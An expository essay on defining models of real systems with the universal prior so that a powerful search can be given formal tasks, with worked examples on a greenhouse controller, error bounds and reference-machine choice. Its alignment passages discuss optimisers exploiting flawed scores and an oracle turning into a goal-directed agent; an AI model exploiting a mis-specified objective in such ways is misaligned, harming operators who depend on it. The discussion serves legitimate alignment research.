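# Defining Models of Real Systems with the Universal Prior, and Using Them to State Tasks for a Powerful Search

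## Why a powerful search needs a model nobody can write down

The universal prior is a probability distribution over computer programs that gives shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 as a general method of prediction. Theorists later found that it can also define a mathematical model of a real system, such as a factory, a city or a person, from recorded observations, even where nobody could write the model by hand. Such a definition would be useful because many practical problems would become search problems if somebody could first state them mathematically.

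### Tasks that are already mathematics

A *powerful search* is a procedure that takes a set of candidates and a formally defined score, and returns a candidate with the highest or nearly the highest score. For a set X and a score s, the ideal version returns

x* = argmax s(x), over all x in X,

where "argmax" means the candidate at which the score peaks, as opposed to the peak value. Brute force can do this for any finite set and any computable score, but only by scoring every candidate. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend), imagines a much cheaper procedure in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*. His box finds the best string of n bits for about n times the cost of scoring one string, where brute force scores all 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000 the comparison is between 1,000 evaluations and roughly 10³⁰¹. Christiano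 accepts that no real procedure achieves this in the worst case, and he offers the box as a simplified stand-in for machine learning.

*How to safely use an optimizer* describes a weaker box, which returns an element with an impressively good score. Its user has no guarantee that the element is the best one, or that no other purpose influenced the choice. The score alone therefore has to rule out every unacceptable candidate.

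A *formal task* consists of a set of candidates and a score for each, both defined without relying on human judgement. Take the task of finding a short proof of a stated theorem. The candidates are all text files of up to 10,000 characters. The score is 0 if a proof-checking program rejects the file, and otherwise 10,001 minus the file's length. If any proof fits within the limit, the search returns the shortest.

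A winning chess program is nearly as easy to specify. The candidates are programs of up to a million bits, each with a fixed allowance of computing steps per move, and a program's score is the number of points it wins in 1,000 games against a fixed opponent. The top candidate might be little more than a table of replies to that opponent's habits, so a better score is the program's worst result against any opponent of the same size. That score takes far more computation, but it is still a formula, and everything in it comes from the rules of chess.

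A user of the discussion forum LessWrong, jacobt, based a proposal on tasks of this kind in *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a post that was online by May 2012. Each problem includes an "answer scorer", a short program that reads an answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. In the post's example, the task is to select numbers from 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that add up to zero. The post explains its sample answer with the sum 4 + 5 − 3 − 6 = 0, but the answer itself lists the wrong positions and so selects −5 instead of −3. The total is then −2, and the scorer would return 0 even though a human reader sees at once what the author meant.

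Now take the task "run this greenhouse well". The candidates are no trouble: they are control programs that read the thermometers and humidity sensors and set the vents, the heating and the water. A measure of success is available as well, if the owner will settle for the year's sales minus the year's costs. (Whether profit is really what the owner means by "well" is a separate difficulty.) The score of a control program π would then be

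s(π) = Σ P(h | π) · v(h), summed over every possible log h of the year,

where v(h) is the profit shown in the log and P(h | π) is the probability that this greenhouse produces that log when π controls it. Somebody could type out the set of control programs and the function v in an afternoon. The missing part is P. In chess the rules tell us what follows from each move, and no comparable document exists for the greenhouse.

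Trying controllers on the real greenhouse can't replace P, because each trial takes a year and the search needs a mathematical score as its input. The laws of physics aren't enough to define P by themselves, because P also depends on the greenhouse's soil and seedlings, the people who work there and future weather. Invention and design are on jacobt's list of suitable tasks, but with the proviso "if we have a model of physics to verify the invention against".

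Engineers write approximate models of greenhouses that can work well for ordinary purposes, but the errors in a model matter much more when a powerful search uses it. Suppose the equations leave out grey mould. They would then predict that a controller can save heat by keeping the vents shut and the air saturated, without harming the crop. In a real greenhouse, mould would destroy the crop. An engineer comparing twenty sensible settings may never come across that controller, but a search over all controllers will return it if it scores even a cent higher than the rest.

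### Writing a model, computing it and defining it

The phrase "the 10¹⁰⁰th prime number" describes exactly one number. Nobody has written down its digits, and no known method could compute them in practice, although a ten-line program would eventually print them given enough time and memory. Mathematicians still know a good deal about this number, including that it is odd and, from the theory of how primes thin out, that it is about 2.35 × 10¹⁰².

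The same distinctions apply to models. Writing a model of the greenhouse means setting out the equations and filling in their constants. Computing a model means getting its predictions from a machine in a tolerable time. Defining a model only requires stating a condition that exactly one probability distribution satisfies. The greenhouse problem looked hopeless because it seemed to require writing a model.

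Some quantities can be defined even though no general method can compute them. Let B(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-bit program takes before it stops, ignoring programs that never stop. B(n) is a definite whole number for each n. But no program can compute B(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to decide which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. The universal prior is also defined exactly, but no program can calculate its values exactly. A powerful search in the ideal sense needs only the definition. A real machine would have to reason its way to useful facts about a quantity it cannot calculate, as mathematicians do with the distant prime.

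### The proposal in four steps

A *program* here is a finite string of bits that a computer can run. A *universal computer* can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. Anyone using the universal prior must choose one universal computer, the *reference machine*, on which to measure the length of programs. A *prior* assigns probabilities before any evidence comes in, and *conditioning* revises them in light of the evidence. In the simplest case, conditioning removes every possibility that the evidence contradicts and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. For example, if three programs start with weights in the ratio 4:2:1 and the observations contradict the heaviest, the other two end up with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

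Programs make a good set of hypotheses because they exclude so little. The underlying assumption, as Schmidhuber (2003) states it in *The New AI*, is that the environment draws its responses from some computable probability distribution. He calls this assumption weak and argues that if it were false, nobody could formally specify the environment at all. It is far weaker than the assumption behind most earlier work on learning to act, which is that the best next action depends on the current input alone.

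A *reward* is a number that arrives with each observation and measures how well things are going. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the usual setting, in which the agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and each side's next output may depend on everything they have exchanged so far.

The proposal then runs as follows.

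1. Fix a record, which is a finite string of past observations together with the actions and rewards that accompanied them, where there were any.
2. Condition the universal prior on the record. The surviving programs, each with its new share of the weight, make up the *defined model*, and this mixture stands in for the greenhouse.
3. Add rewards. Each program in the mixture must now accept an action at every step and return a reward along with the observation, for instance the day's profit.
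4. Maximise. Ask the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a stated number of future steps, the *horizon*.

"Expected" means averaged over the mixture. Suppose the two surviving programs have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A bold policy earns 90 under the likelier program and 30 under the other, while a cautious policy earns 60 under both. The bold policy has an expected reward of 70, so the search selects it. With the full universal prior, the average runs over infinitely many programs, but the instruction is the same. It contains no unexplained word such as "greenhouse" or "well", and the real greenhouse affects the calculation only through the record.

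People who discuss powerful searches tend to arrive at a simpler version of this plan. A commenter on jacobt's post objected that anyone with the proposed optimiser could ask it for a good approximate model of real-world observations, and then for a good plan under that model. The commenter was warning that this would turn a supposedly harmless problem-solver into a system with goals in the world. Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* sets out the same design under the name "unaligned benchmark". The operator gathers data from many sensors, including a reward channel, then uses the optimiser once to find a program that predicts the data and again to find a policy that earns high reward against that program. This version relies on a single program, whereas conditioning the universal prior keeps every program that fits the data.

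The parts of the proposal come from different decades and had different purposes. Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence continues, and his theory doesn't cover choosing actions. Schmidhuber describes adding actions as a natural next step, since an optimal and formally describable way to predict should make it possible to build a machine that chooses actions to maximise predicted reward. Marcus Hutter worked this out from 2000 onwards, partly on a grant Schmidhuber held for unifying universal induction with decision theory, and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

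Solomonoff and Hutter aimed for a predictor or an agent that would work in any environment. Christiano applied the same tools to one particular system, a human being. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano 2011) discussed attempts to specify a person mathematically using program length, and ways those attempts go wrong. Four months later, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) used such a specification to define a goal in terms of what a person would conclude after long reflection. Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction.

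### Reasoning as if computing were free

Nobody can carry out the four steps as they stand, but chess shows why they are still worth studying. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time would play. It would follow every line of play to its end, work backwards, and choose a move that preserves the best result. He estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so the method was impractical, but it defined what practical chess programs approximate. Someone who cannot say what to run even on an unlimited machine lacks a problem statement, and faster hardware will not provide one. The greenhouse problem was in that position before anyone had a way to define P.

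Assuming unlimited computing power also makes faults easier to find. If the policy that exactly maximises the stated score would be a disaster, the fault must lie in the score, because the search did not stop too early. Christiano similarly argues that his box is worth studying because it is easier to analyse than machine learning, and because even a proof that nobody could use it safely would show what a solution to the harder problem must look like.

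By Schmidhuber's account, most AI researchers neglected the theory of universal prediction for decades, partly because they thought it required too much computation. He concedes that its most general methods are incomputable and only asymptotically optimal. A method can be asymptotically optimal even if it matches the best possible one only after a delay of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is too long for any practical use. Schmidhuber responds by applying the same approach to a smaller set of predictors. His example replaces the mixture of all programs with a weighted mixture of the forecasts from 1,000 commercial stock-market packages. If one of them is close to the truth, the mixture should soon predict almost as well as that one, even though its user does not know which one it is. This is a fair defence of mixtures but a weaker defence of the universal prior, because the guarantee now depends on somebody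 having included a good package.

A more serious objection is that a theory that assumes unlimited computing leaves out decisions that only limited machines have to make. An unlimited machine can calculate the last digit of the distant prime, but a limited one has to decide how likely each digit is and whether finding out is worth the effort. Critics add that models of limited reasoning explain features of human thought that count only as irrational under the ideal theory. They would rather start with a finite machine and take the limit at the end, and they can cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who traced many paradoxes of probability to taking limits too early.

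Defenders usually reply that they use only idealised operations that ordinary computation can approximate as closely as desired, given enough time. They also rule out machines that are simply assumed to be able to decide whether any program halts. These restrictions avoid the contradictions, but they don't guarantee that a practical approximation will behave anything like the ideal.

So the faults that such work uncovers are probably a better guide to real machines than its guarantees. A guarantee may fail as soon as the search is imperfect, but a badly chosen score is still a fault, and a better search only gets closer to the wrong answer. Even the faults may not carry over completely, because machine learning improves a policy in small steps, and at each step the current policy can help judge the next. A single call to Christiano's box does not allow this. He therefore thinks a proof that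 nobody can align the box would be only slightly bad news for machine learning.

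## Conditioning the universal prior on a record

The only thing missing from the greenhouse task was a probability distribution over the logs the greenhouse might produce. The universal prior is a distribution over strings of bits, and a log is a string of bits once its file format is fixed. The simplest case to start with has no actions or rewards. Bits arrive one at a time, and the task is to give a probability for the next one.

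### The formula

Let U be a reference machine that reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output bit by bit onto another, without ever going back to change what it has written. For any finite string x, the universal prior is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output on U begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter's short guide, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains M(x) through an experiment. If the machine receives fair coin flips in place of a program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the chance.

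The sum would be infinite if every string of bits counted as a separate program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so the strings of each length would add 1 to the total. To keep the sum finite, the prior allows only a *prefix-free* set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add to 1. Adding the string 11 would break the condition, because 110 and 111 begin with it.

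The weights of a prefix-free set of programs add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. An endless run of coin flips begins with the program p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). No run can begin with two programs from the set, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the set prefix-free by counting only minimal programs. A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine print x and no shorter beginning of it does.

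Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Solomonoff described a way to rescale the two values to remove this shortfall. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, while Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards it mainly as a formal by-product of the definition. Nothing below depends on which reading is right.

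### The same prior as a mixture of distributions

Real logs contain noise, so the hypotheses ought to include programs that give probabilities as well as programs that print one fixed sequence. Write ν for a distribution that a program can specify, and K(ν) for its *complexity*, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The mixture form of the prior is

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

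Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives the basic result connecting the two forms: M and ξ differ by at most a constant factor. (The list of distributions has to include some whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because no program can list all the proper ones and nothing else.)

Deterministic programs can amount to a mixture of random processes because a program can copy its own input. Suppose that the instruction "copy the rest of the input to the output" takes 6 bits. When the input consists of coin flips, this instruction makes the machine output random bits. To print a particular 8-bit string this way, the machine must read the 6-bit instruction followed by the string itself. This 14-bit program has weight 2⁻¹⁴ = 2⁻⁶ × 2⁻⁸, where 2⁻⁶ is the prior weight of the random process and 2⁻⁸ is the probability that a fair coin produces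 the string.

### Conditioning, with a worked example

The joint probability that ν is the source and that the record is x is w(ν) · ν(x). The total probability of the record, over all possible sources, is ξ(x). Dividing the one by the other gives Bayes' rule:

P(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

These posterior weights make up the defined model. It assigns probability ξ(x0)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 0, which is the average of the individual predictions, weighted by the posterior weights.

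Suppose the record is 01010101 and only three programs matter. Program A is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. Program B is 6 bits long and prints random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Program C is 17 bits long and prints eight alternating bits, then only zeros. The lengths are assumed for this example, since the true ones depend on the reference machine.

| Program | Prior weight | Probability of the record | Product × 2¹⁷ | Posterior |
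|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 128 | 128/137 |
| B | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁸ | 8 | 8/137 |
| C | 2⁻¹⁷ | 1 | 1 | 1/137 |

B starts with sixteen times the weight of A, but it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the eight recorded bits, so its weight halves eight times and ends at one sixteenth of A's. A and C fit the record equally well, so the ratio of 128 to 1 between them comes entirely from the 7 extra bits in C. The three weights are therefore in the ratio 128 to 8 to 1. For the ninth bit, A and C both predict 0 with certainty and B assigns it probability 1/2, so the defined model's probability of a 0 is (128 + 4 + 1)/137 = 133/137, or about 97%.

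If the ninth bit is 0, the scaled weights become 128, 4 and 1. C's share rises slightly, from 1/137 to 1/133, because C gave that bit probability 1 and B did not. If the tenth bit is then 1, C's weight drops to zero because C gave that bit probability zero. A then holds 64/65 of the weight and B holds the rest. If the tenth bit is 0 instead, A is eliminated, leaving B and C at 2 to 1. One more zero would make B and C equal, and every further zero would double C's odds against B.

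### Dominance and the error bound

With infinitely many programs in the mixture, nobody can draw up such a table. It is still possible to prove that the predictions are good in total, and the proof needs only one property of the mixture:

1. ξ(x) is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), one for each distribution in the list.
2. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term.
3. For a computable distribution μ, this gives ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), for every string x.

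The mixture always assigns a record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ assigns it, however long the record becomes. This property is called *dominance*, and it also holds for M, with a different constant.

Dominance limits the mixture's *log loss*, a common measure of error. A predictor that gives probability q to the bit that arrives has a loss of −log₂ q, which is 0 if it was certain of that bit and 1 bit if it gave both values equal probability. Its total loss over a record x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x. The mixture's total therefore exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits. In the example, A has zero loss on the record. A, B and C together give the record a probability of 137/2¹⁷, which is a loss of 9.9 bits, just under the limit of 10 set by A's length.

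In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on squared error. Assume now that the data really come from a computable distribution μ. Let Sₜ be the expected value of (q − p)² at step t, where p is the true probability that the next bit is 0 and q is the mixture's probability. The derivation has four steps:

1. At any single step, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) gives 2(q − p)² ≤ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The right-hand side is the average, over the bit that arrives, of the logarithm of its true probability divided by its probability under the mixture.
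2. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its bits, so these logarithms add up over n steps to ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). Twice the total expected squared error is then at most the average of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) over the records that μ produces.
3. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 2^K(μ), so its logarithm is at most K(μ) · ln 2.
4. Hence S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), or about 0.35 · K(μ), however long the sequence runs.

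If the true distribution has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 347, even though the method starts with no knowledge of the source. Over a million predictions, the average is below 0.00035. The expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by 0.5 or more is under 1,400, no matter how many predictions are made.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. For example, a program of about 1,000 bits can print a million zeros and then 900 bits with no pattern, because it only needs to contain the 900 bits and a short instruction. No method could do much better than guessing on those 900 bits, at a squared error of about 1/4 per bit, so they account for about 225 of the permitted total of 347. If someone stopped recording just before those bits, the defined model would have predicted the record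 almost perfectly but would be about to fail.

This matters for the greenhouse because the controller runs after the record ends. The theorem bounds the total prediction error over the infinite future, not the error in any particular year. A longer record helps because, on average, less of that total remains after it, but it cannot exclude a rule that first takes effect next spring. C is a small example of such a rule.

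The bound covers only predictions, so it also doesn't imply that the leading program resembles the system that produced the record. For example, one program can output alternating bits by flipping a stored bit, and another by counting its steps and printing the remainder on division by two. Their outputs always agree, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights, which depends only on their lengths. Similarly, a program that predicts greenhouse logs well might compute the growth of each plant, use statistical formulas with no part that corresponds to a plant, or even simulate some other world in which the log appears as an output. A user who wants to give the search a task about the plants rather than the log therefore can't assume that the defined model contains a variable for them.

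### The choice of reference machine

All the lengths so far are lengths on some reference machine. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U is universal, there is a fixed string c, an interpreter, that makes U behave like V: given c followed by p, U prints whatever V prints when given p. Every program for V thus has a counterpart for U that is longer by ℓ(c) bits. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on U, it follows that

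K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + ℓ(c), and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(c)) · M_V(x).

This is the *invariance theorem*. The interpreter depends on the two machines and not on x, and the same argument works in the other direction with another interpreter. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) verified many properties of this kind of complexity with HOL4, a program that checks proofs. The work covers the invariance theorem and Kraft's inequality.

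How much the constant matters in practice depends on the length of the record. An interpreter for one programming language written in another might take 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. Switching machines could then add about 277,000 to the bound on total squared error. A greenhouse with twenty 16-bit sensors, read once a minute, produces 168 million bits a year, so over a year the addition averages less than 0.002 per bit. With a record of only eight bits, the predictions depend almost entirely on the choice of machine.

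The difference between machines can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose a machine V runs C when given the one-bit program 0, and runs any program that begins with 1 by passing the remaining bits to the old machine. V is universal. On V, the lengths of C, A and B are 1, 11 and 7 bits, and after the record 01010101, C has 99.9% of the posterior weight. Sterkenburg stresses that the order of the choices matters. The difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero if two machines are fixed before the record grows, but the difference can be arbitrarily large if the machines are picked after the record is fixed.

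Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make the same freedom explicit. A mixture that gives 1% of its weight to any universal mixture and 99% to a single computable distribution of one's choice is still universal. They also point out that a machine might have no program shorter than m bits, in which case the theory can't guarantee fewer than m mistakes on a fixed sequence. They are mainly concerned with agents that act, for which the choice of machine does far more damage.

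C is the kind of hypothesis Nelson Goodman described in 1955. He defined an emerald as *grue* if it has been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Neth argues that the green hypothesis has the shorter program only on a "natural" machine, and that the grue hypothesis has the shorter one on a "gruesome" machine. A supporter of the universal prior therefore can't justify favoring green by program length alone, because the prior itself gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

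Choosing the simplest universal machine doesn't settle which one to use, because measuring the simplicity of machines requires a language to describe them, and the same question arises about that language. In 2010, Markus Müller considered universal machines that imitate one another at random, hoping that machines that are hard to imitate would end up with little weight, but he proved that the process has no stable distribution over the set of all machines. Five years later, Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the question of which machine to choose. Sterkenburg allows that a successful argument for a most natural machine might exist, but observes that it would have to come from outside the theory, whose guarantees apply to all universal machines alike.

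The usual reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. Two universal priors dominate each other up to constants, so neither gives probability zero to an event to which the other gives positive probability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this condition, the two priors' forecasts of the entire remaining future converge to each other as the shared record grows, with probability 1 under either prior. On the rigged machine V, for example, a single 1 in the tenth place ends C's lead.

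Neth accepts the theorem but points out three limitations. Because it holds only with probability 1, two such priors can disagree forever on exceptional sequences. It also gives no time by which the priors must agree, so it gives no reason to expect green over grue after any particular number of emeralds. Finally, computable approximations to two such priors, which are the only versions anyone could run, need not converge.

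These objections are serious for anyone who wants the universal prior to determine what it is rational to believe. They matter less when the prior is used as a definition, because a definition only has to be exact, and fixing any machine makes it exact. The people who write the definition can reduce the effect of their choice of machine by using an ordinary programming language, with no special provision for the system they want to model, and gathering a record much longer than any plausible interpreter. The choice will still affect the result, so they should make it before they see which policy the search returns.

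### Why should shorter programs get more weight?

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter writes that Solomonoff's prior solves the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities. That claim requires a reason to give short programs as much weight as the prior does.

One argument for the universal weights is that the obvious alternative, equal weights, works badly. Legg gives the example of a coin about which nothing is known. If the hypotheses are "biased towards heads", "biased towards tails" and "fair", equal weights give the fair coin a probability of 1/3. If they are "biased" and "fair", it gets 1/2. The answer depends on how the possibilities are divided up. Equal weights are also impossible for an infinite list of hypotheses, since any positive number added to itself forever exceeds 1. The universal weights are less arbitrary, because a computable one-to-one relabelling of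 the hypotheses changes them by at most a constant factor.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and a similar limit holds for any smaller probability, so sufficiently long programs must all have very small weights. But this constraint is weak, because it permits a prior that rises with length up to a million bits and only then begins to fall. Such a prior would favour C over A.

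The coin-flip experiment seems to give more reason to favor short programs, because it treats all endless input tapes alike and more tapes begin with a given short program than with a given long one. Sterkenburg replies that the uniform coin flips aren't essential. A theorem shows that other computable random sources, such as a biased coin, produce exactly the same family of priors when used with suitable universal machines. Under that description, a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone, so the connection with simplicity looks like a feature of one way of writing the prior down.

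His more important objection is that the proofs do not depend on simplicity. The derivation of dominance used the fact that w(μ) is positive, and the bounds hold with −log₂ w(μ) in place of K(μ). Suppose the weights of A and C were swapped. After eight alternating bits, C would lead A by 128 to 1. If the bits kept alternating forever, the new mixture would make one very bad prediction, at the tenth bit, which eliminates C. The coin-tosser B would then lead A by 2 to 1, so the mixture would give the correct eleventh bit a probability of only 2/3. But B's weight relative to A halves with each further bit, and by the twentieth bit the mixture would give the correct bit a probability above 99%, much like the original. If the bits switched to zeros after the eighth, the new mixture would do better than the original. The theorems therefore justify keeping every program in the mixture, but they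 do not show that short programs are more often true.

A partial reply is that the weights 2^(−K) dominate every other weighting that a program could compute, in the same sense in which the mixture dominates every computable distribution. A cleverer computable weighting can therefore gain at most a constant number of bits over the universal one, whatever the world is like. This makes the universal weighting a cautious choice when nobody knows which weighting is best, but it doesn't show that the universal weighting is a likely guide to the truth, and the constant again depends on the machine.

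The remaining support for the prior is empirical. Physicists have found that short equations account for many observations, and simpler theories have often predicted new ones. This is a good reason to expect the greenhouse to obey short laws, but it can't justify the prior without circularity, because inferring future success from past success already relies on induction.

More recent evidence comes from machine learning. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of neural networks at random and recorded which functions from bit strings to a single bit the networks computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method, appeared far more often, roughly in proportion to 2 to the minus the description length. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why trained networks cope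 well with new data, and they note a likeness to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but the comparison nearly empty, because any computable predictor approximates the universal prior under some choice of universal machine and cut-offs. The experiment supports one particular bias that happens to suit many real problems. That is encouraging for someone who picks an ordinary programming language as the reference machine, but it does not extend to universal priors in general.

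### Is the world computable?

Solomonoff's bound assumes that the data come from a computable distribution, the assumption Schmidhuber called weak. Random data can satisfy it, because only the distribution needs to be computable. The outcome of a million fair coin tosses has no short description, but the distribution "each side with probability 1/2" has a very short one. Sterkenburg still considers computability a real assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face.

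The log-loss bound makes no assumption about what produced the record. Dominance holds for every string, so the mixture's total log loss on any record is at most K(ν) bits more than that of a computable predictor ν. Suppose the nth bit records whether the nth program halts. No program can predict this sequence reliably, and the mixture isn't guaranteed to either, but it will do nearly as well as any program that partly succeeds, to within the same bound. Uncomputable quantities often cause less trouble than this. If a coin's bias is a number whose digits no program can generate, a computable bias correct to three or four decimal places predicts a million tosses almost as well, and specifying those digits takes about ten bits.

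Over a finite period, the assumption excludes almost nothing. A greenhouse could produce only finitely many logs in a year, and a large enough program could contain a table with a probability for each. But such a program could be too long for Solomonoff's bound to be useful. Always predicting one half gives a squared error of at most 1/4 per bit, so over n bits the bound improves on that guarantee only if K(μ) is less than about 0.72n. The greenhouse's yearly log is 168 million bits. If the true distribution takes 10 million bits to specify, including the soil, the staff and the local weather, the average squared error is at most about 0.02. If it takes 200 million bits, the bound is weaker than the guarantee from always predicting one half. For a defined model, then, the important question is whether an adequate description of the system is much shorter than the record, which depends partly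 on what the record contains.

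## Choosing the record, and modelling a system one can act on

Before conditioning the universal prior on a record, someone has to decide which system to model, which sensors to log, which logged bits count as inputs, and how far back the log should go. The prior does not help with these decisions. They determine which questions a search can later put to the model, and some choices lead the model to assign high probability to wrong answers.

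### Where the system ends

For the greenhouse, a narrow record might hold one indoor temperature and the position of the heating switch. A wide one would add the outdoor weather, the staff rota and the price of tomatoes. Extra sensors cost money to install and give every program more bits to predict, but can otherwise do little harm. For example, if the last digit of an outdoor reading is pure noise, every reasonable program loses the same 3.3 bits on it, so the ratios between the programs' weights do not change.

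Even if the log covers only the greenhouse, the model may include more, since a program can simulate far more than it outputs. Christiano warned in 2011 that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be essentially that description. The usual set-up also places whoever chooses the actions outside the modelled system, although a real controller runs on a computer in the same world as the greenhouse.

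The inputs should be only the bits that the search will later control. Counting the outdoor temperature as an input would remove the need to forecast the weather, but the policy supplies every input, so a search for high profit would return a policy that chooses a warm January, which it can't do in reality. Prices should be outputs for the same reason, even if the greenhouse has some influence on them. Legg gives the stock market as an example of something a predictor can treat as unaffected by its own behaviour, provided the predictor is not wealthy enough to move it. A designer who is unsure whether the greenhouse affects prices doesn't have to decide, because outputs can depend on earlier inputs and some of the programs in the mixture will include that influence.

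The record's format also matters a little. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter acknowledges that his agent depends on the choice of input and output spaces, but he expects no bias if the spaces are simple enough, such as all strings of 2¹⁶ bits. The practical equivalent is to log raw readings in a plain format.

Age alone is a poor reason to discard data. Suppose a ten-year log includes the replacement of a boiler. A program can encode the date in about 12 bits, since the log covers 3,650 days, and describe the new boiler in a few hundred more. With those extra bits, it can still use the older data to model everything that did not change, such as how the glass holds heat.

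### Models that take inputs

An *interactive model* is a program that receives an action at each step and returns an observation. Hutter pictures it as a machine that reads each action from one tape and then writes an observation onto another. For actions a₁…aₙ and observations x₁…xₙ, write

ν(x₁…xₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)

for the probability that the model ν returns those observations when somebody supplies those actions. The double bar separates what the model predicts from what it merely receives.

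Interactive models must satisfy the *chronological condition*, which allows an output to depend only on inputs that have already arrived. Formally, if two sequences of actions agree up to step n, the model must give x₁…xₙ the same probability under both. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states the condition in this form and warns that such models, though called "conditional semimeasures", are not joint distributions over actions and observations, because they assign no probability to the actions.

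Without this condition, the method would go wrong. An operator who has just seen a cold night will often turn the heating up the next morning, so tomorrow's switch position is evidence about tonight's temperature. A finished log contains both, and a program that could look ahead would fit the log better than one that couldn't. A search using that program would then leave the heating off tomorrow to make tonight warmer. The same mistake can occur if the file stores each temperature before the switch setting that preceded it, because the programs then receive effects before their causes.

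The mixture and the posterior have the same form as before, with the actions to the right of the bar:

ξ(x₁…xₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x₁…xₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ),

P(ν | record) = 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x₁…xₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ).

Hutter introduced this mixture in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and showed that any two universal mixtures of this kind dominate each other, as they do in the case without actions.

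The posterior leaves out the probability of the recorded actions, which is usually harmless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) helps to explain why. It describes a policy with the same kind of object as an environment, but with the roles reversed, so that the object gives the probability of each action from the history so far. The probability of the whole record is then the policy's factor multiplied by the environment's factor. The policy's factor is the same for every ν, so it cancels when we divide by the total. The cancellation assumes that whoever chose the actions had no information beyond the recorded history.

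### Observing an action and setting it

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small example to show what happens when this assumption fails. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and someone builds a model from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert knew. When the expert reaches for a box, the model always predicts correctly that the prize is in it. Now suppose a machine uses the model to act, picking a box at random and conditioning on its own choice as if the expert had made it. The model then predicts with certainty that the prize is in the chosen box, although the correct probability is one half.

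Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and x for what follows. The two ways of updating are

observed action: P(θ | a, x) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(x | θ, a),

set action: P(θ | do(a), x) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ, a),

where "∝" means equal up to rescaling and do(a) is the standard notation, due to Judea Pearl, for an action that somebody imposes from outside. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ). An expert's choice is evidence about what the expert knew. A choice made in ignorance of θ is not, so that factor has to go. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers avoid the mistake without thinking about it, because they never treat actions as random variables. Each action simply selects one distribution from a family, which is also how an interactive model works.

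They also simulated an imitator of an expert who chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25, and the expert picks the best one 60% of the time. In two of three twenty-round runs, an imitator that treated its own past choices as observations settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as imposed, it chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence, but the formula explains the result. An imitator that treats its own choices as observations counts each one as expert advice to repeat it.

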